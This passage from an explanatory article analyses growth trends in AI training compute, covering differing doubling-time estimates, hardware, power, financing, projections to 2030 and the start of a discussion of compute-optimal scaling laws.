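| OpenAI, 2018 | 15 well-known results | 2012–2018 | 11.5× | 3.4 months |
| alexlyzhov | Largest runs | 2018–2021 | under 1.3× | over 3 years |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 72 regular-scale | 2010–2022 | 4.3× | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 16 large-scale | 2015–2022 | 2.3× | 9.9 months |
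| Epoch AI, 2024 | 333 notable | 2010–2024 | 4.1× | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Top 10 at release | 2010–2024 | 5.3× | 5.0 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Top 10 at release | 2018–2024 | 4.2× | 5.8 months |
| Our World in Data | Notable | 2010–2026 | 4.3× | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | Top 5 language models | since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Sevilla and colleagues got a doubling time of 5.6 months when they started from 2010 and 5.7 months when they started from 2012. The end date matters much more. When they cut their data off at AlphaZero, a DeepMind system from December 2017, the doubling time fell to 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's result. So OpenAI's arithmetic was sound, and compute did grow that fast in those years, at least among the models that people recorded.

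From AlphaZero to February 2022, the same data give a doubling time of 4.5 months. The doubling time for the whole period is 5.7 months, longer than in either part, because there is a drop between the two trend lines. The first line ends at about 1e21 FLOP and the second starts at about 5e19, twenty times lower, so a single line through all the models is flatter than both. Very large models from 2016 and 2017 explain some of the drop, but a fivefold drop remains without them. Short stretches of this data can give misleading slopes even when each contains dozens of models.

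The estimated growth rate also depends on how the frontier is defined. Sevilla and colleagues first picked out large-scale models by eye, then found that a threshold of 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models released around the same time reproduced their choice. In 2024, Epoch AI replaced this definition with models that were in the top 10 by training compute when released, which is simpler and less sensitive to outliers. On data from 2010 to May 2024, the old definition gives growth of 3.7-fold a year and the new one gives 5.3-fold. Using any cutoff from the top 5 to the top 20 changes the result little, giving between 5.1- and 5.5-fold.

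Training compute has grown more slowly for notable models overall than for the top 10 because many notable models are small. A researcher can still set a record on a narrow benchmark with modest compute. If the two trend lines from the 2024 analysis held for fourteen years, the gap between the top 10 and the typical notable model would widen by a factor of 36.

Training compute for language models grew unusually fast because they started far behind. GPT-1 took 1.8e19 FLOP in June 2018, hundreds of times less than the largest image and translation models of the time. Less than two years later, GPT-3 took about 17,000 times as much as GPT-1. No developer could have sustained that pace, which was possible only because other kinds of AI had already shown how to train at a larger scale. Epoch AI measured growth of 9.5-fold a year for notable language models from June 2017 to May 2024. Among the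 top 10 language models, it found that growth slowed to 5.0-fold a year around June 2020, about when GPT-3 came out. The interval for that later rate is wide, at 3.1- to 7.3-fold.

Trends within single companies are even less certain. The same analysis puts growth at 5.3-fold a year for OpenAI's top models, 4.9-fold for Google DeepMind's and 7.1-fold for Meta's. The interval for OpenAI runs from 2.5-fold to 10.2-fold.

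### The effect of two AlphaGo models

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero in 2017 to play the board game Go. Most of their compute went into simulating games for the systems to learn from. By the estimates of the time, both used far more compute than any earlier model, and AlphaGo Zero used about 2e23 FLOP.

A single model with unusually high compute, such as AlphaGo Zero, can greatly distort a trend. Compute grew roughly 13-fold a year from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, but only about 1.2-fold a year from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3. Without AlphaGo Zero, growth from AlexNet to GPT-3 is just under sixfold a year, with no sign of speeding up or slowing down sharply. OpenAI's analysis ended near this high point and alexlyzhov's began there, which largely explains why one found very fast growth and the other found almost none.

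An unusually high point near the end of a period makes a fitted line steeper, and one near the start makes it flatter. A high point in the middle raises the line but barely changes its slope. Epoch AI's results for the top 10 models from 2010 to 2024 follow this pattern. The overall growth rate is 5.3-fold a year with or without the two AlphaGo models. If the line can bend, the rate after 2018 is 3.3-fold a year with them and 4.2-fold without them. If the line can also jump, those post-2018 rates are 4.4-fold and 4.8-fold.

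Sevilla and colleagues found the same effect in models that set a new compute record between 2016 and 2022. The doubling time was 8.5 months with the two AlphaGo models and 7.5 months without them. Removing them also made the fit much tighter, raising R² (the share of the variation that the line accounts for) from 0.66 to 0.93. The sample grew from seven models to nine, because smaller models released after the AlphaGo models now counted as records.

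Epoch AI had good reason to leave the two models out of its preferred fit. They played one game and generated nearly all their own data, so their compute is weak evidence of how fast a developer could scale up a language or image model. But excluding points after seeing their effect is always slightly questionable. Reinforcement learning has also since become a normal part of training language models, so a rule that excludes compute spent on generating attempts would now remove part of the trend the fit is supposed to measure.

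The AlphaGo models do not account for all the fast growth before 2018, either. OpenAI's appendix gives 79 petaflop/s-days for Google's neural translation system, which came out in September 2016. That is about 14,000 times AlexNet's figure from four years earlier, or nearly 11-fold growth a year. The estimate is shaky, though. Google trained the production version on 100 to 1,000 times more data than the version it described in detail, but with fewer passes over the data, so OpenAI multiplied its result by about 32 as a compromise. AlphaGo Zero made this pace appear to continue through 2017.

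Epoch AI's list now gives 6.5e20 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero, about 300 times less than older estimates, and 3.4e20 for AlphaGo Master. The most likely reason is that the new figures leave out the compute used for simulated games. With these figures, neither model set a compute record, and the 300,000-fold increase from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero shrinks to about 1,400-fold. Comparisons between old and new trends therefore depend on which figures each trend uses.

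### How well past trends predicted later models

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, compared GPT-3 with OpenAI's trend line, which predicted a model of 20,000 petaflop/s-days by the day of GPT-3's release. GPT-3 took about 3,600, and was therefore about two and a half doublings, or eight months, behind. A gap of that size is easy to miss on a logarithmic chart that covers eight years, and the report describes the trend as continuing "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3.

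By the end of 2021, the trend line had reached just over a million petaflop/s-days, or 9e25 FLOP. That was more than forty times the highest figure for that year in Epoch AI's list, 2.0e24 FLOP for Google's FLAN 137B. Lohn and Musser calculated that by June 2026 a model on the line would cost more than the gross domestic product of the United States, and they correctly expected the trend to break within two or three years if it had not already. If training compute had doubled every 3.4 months from AlexNet onwards, the largest model of September 2026 would have taken about 3.5e32 FLOP, some 370,000 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

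Lower estimates of the growth rate have predicted training compute more accurately. Epoch AI extrapolated from GPT-3 at four- and fivefold growth a year to calculate how much compute the largest models of 2023 would be expected to use.

| Model | Prediction at 4× a year | Prediction at 5× a year | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1e25 | 3e25 | 2e25 |
| Gemini Ultra (December 2023) | 4e25 | 8e25 | 5e25 |

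Both estimates fall between the predictions, but this is an easy test, because GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra were in the data that produced the growth rates. Epoch AI also fitted trends using only models released before GPT-3. In those trends, training compute grew 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold a year for the top 10. Starting from GPT-3, these rates give between 8e24 and 7e25 FLOP for March 2023, so a forecaster in 2020 could have predicted only the rough order of magnitude.

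Some people extrapolated from the GPT series alone. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, notes that each new GPT had been roughly a hundred times larger than the last, so GPT-5 should have needed about 1e27 FLOP for pretraining. But OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. The highest compute estimate for an OpenAI model did not come close to 1e27 FLOP until a year later, with GPT-6 Astra.

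Training compute grew roughly a hundredfold with each GPT generation through GPT-4, but annual growth fell sharply because the gap between generations kept doubling. Lohn points out that GPT-2 came about 250 days after GPT-1, GPT-3 about 500 days after GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 1,000 days after GPT-3. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5...* made a more cautious forecast that held up better. It predicted that OpenAI's next flagship would take more compute than GPT-4.5, and GPT-6 Astra is estimated to have taken about 4.5 times as much.

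### Has growth slowed since GPT-4?

The growth rates in this table are simple calculations from pairs of Epoch AI's estimates, and they do not come from a published study.

| From | To | Years | Increase | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (4.7e17) | GPT-6 Astra (9.4e26) | 14.0 | 2 billion× | 4.6× |
| GPT-3 (3.1e23) | GPT-4 (2.1e25) | 2.8 | 68× | 4.5× |
| GPT-4 (2.1e25) | GPT-6 Astra (9.4e26) | 3.5 | 45× | 3.0× |

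The growth rate from AlexNet to GPT-6 Astra is the most reliable of the three because it covers the longest period. If GPT-6 Astra's compute were three times the estimate, or a third of it, the rate would still be between 4.3- and 5.0-fold a year.

Growth since GPT-4 looks slower, but the compute estimates are too uncertain to distinguish a sharp slowdown from an acceleration. At four- to fivefold growth a year, the largest model of September 2026 would have taken between 2.7e27 and 5.9e27 FLOP to train, three to six times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. But if the estimate for GPT-4 were six times too high, or the one for Astra six times too low, growth would have been fivefold a year. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 is speculative and could be 31 times too low or too high, which would put growth since GPT-4 at 1.1-fold or 8-fold a year, respectively.

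Starting from GPT-4 also makes growth look slower, because its estimate is nearly eight times the previous record in Epoch AI's list, set nine months earlier by Google's Minerva. Measured from Minerva, growth to GPT-6 Astra is 4.0-fold a year. Other starting points still suggest some slowing, with growth of 3.6-fold a year from GPT-3 and 2.9-fold from Gemini Ultra. Grok 4 reached 5.0e26 in July 2025, so the highest estimate did not quite double in the following fourteen months.

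These rates are lower than the fivefold growth that Epoch AI reports for the top 5 language models since 2020, partly because they track only the largest model to date. GPT-3 was far larger than the language models before it, the largest of which were Google's Meena, at 1.1e23 FLOP, and T5-11B, at 3.3e22. A trend line through the top 5 therefore starts well below GPT-3 and has to rise faster to reach the same level. It would also keep rising if other developers caught up with the leader, even if no model set a new record.

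The top-5 trend may not fully reflect the past year. Epoch AI says that it has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. At fivefold growth a year, that increase would take 5.7 years, which fits data running from early 2020 to late 2025. If the data run to November 2026, the growth rate is closer to fourfold a year.

Any leading model without a compute figure could have used more training compute than GPT-6 Astra, so a new estimate could raise the 2026 record but not lower it. If the figures for GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra are correct, the largest training runs therefore grew at least threefold a year between those two releases.

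## What has driven the growth, and how long can it continue?

Training compute has grown because developers use more chips, run them for longer and buy faster ones. All three have limits. Training runs are getting close to the length beyond which a developer would do better to start later with newer chips and methods. The supply of new computing power grows only about 2.5-fold a year, so fivefold annual growth in training compute requires a rising share of the world's chips. Several analysts expect that growth to slow around the end of the decade.

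### Chips, duration and speed

The hardware formula multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the duration of the run and utilisation. If each of these grows at a steady rate, training compute grows by the product of their rates. Epoch AI fitted a trend to the first three factors for 63 models released since 2018, all in the top 10 by training compute at release.

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
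|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50× to 1.91× | 40% |
| Duration of the run | 1.53× | 1.37× to 1.71× | 33% |
| Speed per chip | 1.41× | 1.36× to 1.48× | 27% |

The three growth rates multiply, so each one's share of the total growth is its logarithm divided by the sum of all three logarithms. The growth rate for the number of chips is 1.69, which has a base-10 logarithm of 0.23. The three logarithms add up to 0.56, so the number of chips accounts for about 40% of the growth.

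The three rates multiply to only 3.6-fold a year, while the training compute of these models grew 4.2-fold. The gap arises mainly because many developers disclose only one or two of the three factors. Among models with data on all three, the product grew 4.3-fold a year. Utilisation may also have risen, by about 1.1-fold a year, but Epoch AI had figures for only 22 models and left it out. The number of chips contributed more in the top 5 models, accounting for 48% of the growth.

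"Speed per chip" includes gains from lower-precision arithmetic, because Epoch AI uses the peak speed for each run's number format. Starting the analysis in 2017 raises the estimated growth in speed from 1.4-fold to 1.6-fold a year, probably because the earlier start captures more of the switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. Chip speed rises in jumps, as each new generation comes out.

GPT-6 Astra's run on more than 100,000 GPUs shows how large clusters have become. OpenAI pretrained the model at the Stargate data centre in Texas, according to a briefing by its vice-president of research, Aidan Clark, reported in 吕's *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (2026) on the Chinese business news site Yicai. Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, puts the speed of the site's Blackwell chips at 2.5e15 FLOP/s each in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, 100,000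 of them would take about 109 days to do the 9.4e26 operations that Epoch AI estimates for Astra.

Faster chips account for more than half of the increase in compute since GPT-4, twice their share in the wider trend. By Nesov's figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 24,000 A100 chips with a speed of 3e14 FLOP/s each, and outside estimates put the run at about 100 days. The newer model used about four times as many chips, each about eight times as fast, for about the same length of time. Chip speed rose this much partly because a Blackwell "chip" is two pieces of silicon in one package. OpenAI said only that it used more than 100,000 GPUs for the newer model, so the true number could be well above that and the run correspondingly shorter.

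### The cost of growth

The performance per dollar of AI chips has grown about 1.49-fold a year since 2023, after inflation, according to Epoch AI. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the cost of the largest runs has to rise by 5 / 1.49, or about 3.4-fold a year, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 3.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth in training compute, and cheaper computation accounts for the rest.

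That 1.49 is an average over a short and uneven period. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell. Lohn and Musser found a similar flat stretch earlier, when renting an A100, released in 2020, bought only 5% more 32-bit computation per dollar than renting a V100, released in 2017. Over longer periods, the usual estimate is an improvement of 1.35- to 1.4-fold a year.

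Costs that grow 3.5-fold a year rise tenfold in 22 months. At that rate, a developer that spends $500 million on a training run today would spend $5 billion on one in under two years and $50 billion in less than four. No developer can afford that growth for long, though some other limit may come first.

### How long a run is worth continuing

Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a certain date. It can start early and train for a long time, or it can wait, start with better chips and methods, and train for less time. Epoch AI estimates that hardware improves 1.35-fold a year per dollar and that training methods improve threefold, in the sense that the same result takes a third of the compute. Together, a year's wait makes each day of training worth 1.35 × 3 = 4.05 times as much. If the chips and methods stay fixed once the run begins, a run of T years that ends on the chosen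 date achieves something proportional to

T × 4.05^(−T)

This is largest when T = 1 / ln(4.05), which is 0.71 years or 8.6 months. In a longer run, the developer loses more by starting with old technology than it gains from the extra time. Epoch AI also reports 8.6 months, with an interval from 6.1 to 14.2 months that is wide mostly because the rate of progress in methods is uncertain. If methods improved sixfold a year, the best length would be under six months.

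Among top-5 language models released since 2020, training runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year. On that trend, runs will reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, although the interval runs from August 2025 to September 2029.

The gains from longer runs shrink well before that limit. In the formula above, doubling a run from 4.3 months to 8.6 uses twice as many chip-hours but improves the result by only 21%. A developer with other uses for its chips might reasonably stop at four or five months. If Astra's run did last about 109 days, it ended well before the limit, so OpenAI could have continued and presumably chose not to.

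A growing budget is another reason to wait, since next year's cluster will be bigger as well as better. Epoch AI judged in its 2024 study, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, that runs would probably not exceed six months if budgets, hardware and methods kept improving at their current rates. It has since dropped budgets from the main calculation, because engineers can add newly bought chips to a run already under way.

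Longer training runs contribute a factor of 1.4 to a fivefold growth trend. If runs stop getting longer, growth falls to 3.6-fold unless developers add chips faster.

### The supply of chips

The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 came to market. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

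Training compute can still grow fivefold a year for a while if supply keeps growing at this rate. If runs get 1.4 times longer each year, the computing power behind the largest run has to grow 3.6-fold a year, and its share of new chips has to grow 1.4-fold a year. Once runs stop getting longer, that share has to double every year.

Training runs can grow at first by using a larger share of the chips that already exist. Analysts usually measure capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would have the same combined speed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. A cluster of 100,000 Blackwell chips equals about 250,000 H100s, or between 1% and 2% of the capacity running at that time.

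But no single developer has access to all the remaining capacity. OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's operating capacity at the end of 2025, including for research and serving its users. If the share used by its largest training run doubled every year, it would equal OpenAI's entire 2025 share in about three years.

OpenAI can also keep increasing its share of the world's compute. Its computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. In a simple case from the same article, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the industry's chip production allows. Sustaining fourfold growth would then require the industry to more than double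 its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this possible only if AI dramatically accelerates economic growth.

In 2024, chip production was limited most by advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory, and by the supply of high-bandwidth memory. Silicon was not scarce, since the 2 million H100s expected that year needed only about 5% of the capacity of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. TSMC was also set to more than double its packaging capacity within the year. AI chip production has therefore been able to grow quickly by taking over existing factory capacity. A commenter on Nesov's post points out that this can happen only once, and that production will then grow no faster than companies can build new factories.

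Supply has not reached that limit yet. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

### Power

An H100 draws 700 watts by itself, but about 1,700 watts with its share of the networking, cooling and other equipment. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s in 2024, which required about 27 megawatts. Epoch AI used this run to estimate the power needed for one of 2e29 FLOP, which is 5,000 times larger and the size that fourfold annual growth would reach by 2030. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24. The run would then need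 about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts, which is the output of several large power stations.

The power required depends heavily on how long the run is assumed to last. Three times Llama's 72 days is about seven months. If developers instead keep their runs to about 109 days, as the estimate for Astra suggests, the same compute would need about 11 gigawatts. A separate extrapolation gives a similar figure. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, found that the performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months and their power requirements doubled every year. Epoch AI estimates that, on that power trend, the largest machine in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts.

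AI companies can afford to generate this much electricity. Epoch AI put the cost of power in 2030 at about 40% of the cost of the chips it would run, and developers can build gas or solar plants in under two years. Expanding the electricity grid takes longer. In the United States, building a new transmission line takes about ten years, getting permission to connect a new power plant takes about five years on average, and large transformers can take two years to arrive. Epoch AI therefore expected power to be the first limit developers would hit, ahead of chips.

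Developers can get around local shortages by spreading a run over several sites. Each site trains on part of a batch, and the sites exchange results before the next update. In one of Epoch AI's examples, data centres across the United States share an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre. Signals take about 0.11 seconds per update, which allows 240 million updates in 300 days, far more than any planned run requires. The amount of data exchanged is a bigger problem. For a model with 16 trillion parameters, each exchange would take about five seconds through a single top-end network switch, which would cap the run at about 3e28 FLOP. But a developer can install more switches and fibre, which cost little compared with the chips. By this estimate, a company could gather between 2 and 45 gigawatts for one distributed run by 2030, compared with 1 to 5 gigawatts at a single campus.

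So far, power has not stopped the largest sites from growing. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page, the record for power capacity at one AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. This implies that computing capacity per watt at the newest sites is growing about 1.4-fold a year, faster than the 1.28-fold annual improvement Epoch AI assumed in 2024.

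### Construction time

A gigawatt data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, so companies have already begun most of the sites that could be the largest in early 2028. The largest known site in November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. The largest that Epoch AI has identified for the period up to January 2028 is Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million. That would be growth of about 2.2-fold a year, compared with 3.3-fold a year on the seven-month doubling trend. This evidence of a slowdown comes from actual building projects, but it is weak because Epoch AI's database covers only about 44% of the world's AI compute and a company could expand a site faster than planned.

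Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, published in September 2025, argues more generally that as developers spend more, they run into constraints that take longer to remove.

| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
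| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Long lead times slow growth because investors want to see what one step earns before they pay for a step ten times larger. Epoch AI estimated that every tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the lead time. On a simple extrapolation, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but these delays would push that to around 2035. The estimate is loose, as the same article later mentions eight months per tenfold increase and says that four is plausible.

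Events since then have cast doubt on the premise that investors would be cautious. The projection assumed that OpenAI's spending on compute would keep growing at its recent rate of 2.2-fold a year. By November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that this spending was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. xAI had also beaten the usual construction schedule by building the first phase of Colossus in 122 days. Lead times do lengthen with scale, but developers have been willing to commit to the next investment before they know how much the last one earned.

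### Money

At the end of 2025, Anthropic had annualised revenue of about $9 billion and plans to spend $50 billion on American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how the company got most of the money without borrowing it directly.

To finance the chips, a separate company borrows up to $34.5 billion from investors, buys more than a gigawatt's worth of Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years, using the lease payments to repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. The main part of this protected debt pays 5.75% interest, and the unprotected debt pays 8.5%. A similar arrangement, in which Google backs the rent payments, raised another $15.2 billion to build five data centres.

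Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. That seems right for the next year or two, especially since Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026. The conclusion is less certain for later years. Investors lent at these rates largely because Broadcom and Google took on much of the risk, and both companies profit when Anthropic uses more TPUs. Broadcom and its partners want to extend the scheme to more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. If each gigawatt needs as much debt as the first, the total would be roughly $700 billion, and suppliers may hesitate to guarantee most of it.

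The largest technology companies have less room to increase their spending than they used to. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would start to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep building. Spending on AI data centres, hardware and networks had already doubled, from 0.7% to 1.4% of American GDP.

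### How earlier forecasts fared

People have predicted the end of this growth almost since OpenAI first measured it. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, a guest post for the research project AI Impacts, Carey (2018) asked how long anyone could afford the 3.5-month doubling time that he took from OpenAI's survey. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million and calculated that the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, depending on how fast computing got cheaper. He put the most a private company could spend at $20 billion, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, and the most the US government could spend at $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, roughly the share spent on the Manhattan Project at its peak. Companies would reach their limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government in five to six. A thousandfold gain from specialised hardware might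 extend the government's limit to ten years.

Carey presented these as upper bounds, and they held. But developers fell behind the trend while they were still spending less than a four-thousandth of what he thought a private company could afford. GPT-3, the record-holder in 2020, probably cost about $4.6 million to train, less than half of Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero. His ceiling for private companies now looks low, too. By Nesov's estimate, the Texas site where OpenAI trained Astra costs $22 billion to $28 billion, although OpenAI will use it for many purposes over several years.

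Carey also reports that Greg Brockman of OpenAI told a US House committee in 2018 that the trend would continue for another five years on existing hardware technology. If it had, a model trained by mid-2023 would have used about 2e28 FLOP. GPT-4, the largest model at the time, used about a thousandth of that.

Lohn and Musser were right in 2022 that the old trend had to break, as the comparison with later models showed, but their reasons held up less well. They named cost, the number of chips and the difficulty of making many chips work together as obstacles. The cost argument was robust. Even if computing per dollar had doubled every two years, the cost of a model on the trend line would have passed American GDP only eleven months later.

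Their estimate of the chip supply was about ten times too high. They assumed that the data-centre share of Nvidia's revenue was also its share of units sold, which gave about 28 million data-centre GPUs a year. Nvidia reportedly shipped 2.64 million in 2022. The mistake hardly affects their conclusion, because at a doubling time of 3.4 months a tenfold error moves the date by less than a year. Rough inputs are therefore enough to rule out a very fast exponential trend, though not to produce a better estimate of growth.

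Lohn and Musser were most wrong about parallel training, which they called arguably the main obstacle to larger models. Their largest example was Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model trained on 4,480 GPUs, with each copy spread over 280 of them. They reported that some experts doubted whether developers could go much further. GPT-4 used about five times as many chips within a year or so, and GPT-6 Astra used more than twenty times as many. Lohn and Musser also advised governments to rely less on buying compute and more on training researchers, because they expected the growth of compute to matter less from then on. That growth slowed from more than elevenfold a year to four- or fivefold, but the largest models of 2026 still used about 3,000 times as much training compute as GPT-3.

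Epoch AI's 2024 study made the opposite case. It concluded that a run of 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, so that fourfold annual growth could continue for the rest of the decade. It considered each limit separately and estimated the largest run that each would allow:

| Limit | Largest feasible run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power, at one campus | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power, spread over many sites | 2e28 to 2e30 |
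| Chip production | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Data | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Delays in communication between chips | 3e30 to 1e32 |

The last row refers to the time signals take to pass through the layers of a network and between chips. A larger model needs more steps in sequence, and once engineers process enough tokens in parallel, each extra one improves the model less.

Two years later, the forecast for chips looks too cautious. Epoch AI estimated that a run of that size would require about 100 million H100-equivalents worldwide by 2030, assuming one developer could get a fifth of them. Manufacturers had sold 20 million by the end of 2025, triple the total a year earlier. Even with slower growth, the total would pass 100 million well before 2030. Training runs have lagged behind, however. Astra used only about a third of the compute that fourfold annual growth from GPT-4 would have implied.

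This gap is hard to explain if physical supply determines how fast training compute grows. Nesov calculated that the full Texas site could train a model with about 4e27 FLOP in 2026, and Astra used about a quarter of that. Either OpenAI could not yet use the whole site, or it had better uses for the rest of the chips. Either way, the largest run was smaller than the available hardware allowed. Epoch AI described its number as feasible rather than expected, and wrote that reaching it depended on whether companies would invest hundreds of billions of dollars. They have done so, but much of the money pays for serving users.

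### Projections to 2030 and beyond

*Slowdown After 2028* predicts the sharpest slowdown of recent projections. Nesov calculates that the speed of the largest training systems rose about 160-fold between 2022 and 2026, or 3.55-fold a year, while their cost rose about 2.35-fold a year. On that trend, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he considers barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he does not expect anyone to build unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. By his reasoning, spending stops rising around 2028, and the hardware then improves only as fast as chips get cheaper, at 1.4-fold a year. The speed of training systems would have grown about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

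Commenters on the post thought the drop was too steep. They argued that chip designers will have to accept lower profits when demand stops growing, so the same money will buy more chips. Nesov replied that even the largest plausible cut in margins would save less than three of those 22 years, because such a cut can happen only once. One commenter expected total chip output to keep rising and put long-run growth at about 1.56-fold a year. All of them accepted that growth would become much slower if spending levelled off, and they disagreed only about how much slower.

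Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* is more optimistic about this decade and argues that current trends in compute, investment, hardware and energy can feasibly continue until 2030. It lists a change in investors' mood, strict regulation, and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons for a slowdown, and the automation of AI research as a possible reason for faster growth. In its May 2026 article, Epoch AI is less confident and expects that developers like OpenAI and Anthropic will slow down within a few years, absorb most of the world's AI compute, or both.

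The table starts from the estimate for GPT-6 Astra and extends it to the end of 2030 at several growth rates.

| Growth per year | Basis for the rate | Largest run at the end of 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 5× | Top-5 language models since 2020 | 9.5e29 |
| 3.5× | Rate needed to reach Epoch AI's 2024 figure | 2e29 |
| 3× | Growth from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra | 1.1e29 |
| 2.5× | Growth in new chip supply | 4.8e28 |
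| 1.4× | Cheaper chips alone, with flat spending | 4.0e27 |

Fivefold growth a year looks unlikely. It would put the largest run of 2030 at or above the top of the range Epoch AI considered feasible given the power available at a single campus, and companies could hardly lengthen their runs enough to help. Growth of 2.5- to 3-fold a year requires no large change in the share of chips that goes to the biggest runs, and the building projects already under way can roughly support it. Growth of 1.4-fold a year would require investment to stop growing almost immediately, but OpenAI and Anthropic are still tripling and quadrupling their spending. Even if investment did stop growing, the largest run of 2030 would use about four times as much compute as Astra, because a company with a constant budget can still replace old chips with better ones.

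## How do engineers divide a fixed compute budget between model size and data?

Because C = 6ND, doubling a model's parameters (N) at a fixed compute budget (C) halves the number of tokens (D) it can train on. A model that is too small eventually gains little from more text, while one that is too large uses up the budget before it has trained on enough. Developers therefore look for the compute-optimal split, which is the N and D that give the lowest loss, L(N, D), while 6ND = C.

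A developer can usually afford its largest run only once, so it cannot find the best split between model size and data by trial and error at full size. Engineers instead train many small models, fit a formula called a scaling law to their losses, and extrapolate. The two best-known scaling laws, from OpenAI in 2020 and DeepMind in 2022, led to very different splits. Several of the largest models of the time followed the first, and the second implied that they were far too big for their compute budgets.

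### OpenAI's advice to favour size

Kaplan and colleagues trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They found that loss follows a power law in model size, data and compute. Each doubling of one of them multiplies the loss by a constant factor, as long as the other two are plentiful. For model size, that factor was 0.95.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) reported that the best model size for a compute budget C grew as C^0.73, and the best number of training tokens as C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text, because large models learned more from each token than small ones did. Reaching a given loss with the least compute meant training a very large model and stopping long before it had finished improving.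 Most of the extra text could go into larger batches, so the number of updates would hardly grow.

Kaplan and colleagues also noticed that their scaling laws would eventually conflict. The law for compute predicted a steadily falling loss, but the law for data put a lower limit on the loss, and the recommended amount of data grew too slowly for that limit to keep falling below the prediction. The two curves crossed at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days (8.6e23 FLOP), a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten. Kaplan and colleagues thought this point was many orders of magnitude away. They suggested that it might be where a model had extracted all the reliable information in text, or simply where the laws broke down. The second explanation turned out to be right, and GPT-3 used more than a third of that compute later the same year.

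Developers mostly put their extra compute into model size. GPT-3 trained on only 1.7 tokens per parameter. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, the same number as GPT-3. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and trained on slightly fewer tokens than Gopher, which left it with only 0.5 tokens per parameter.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split in three ways:

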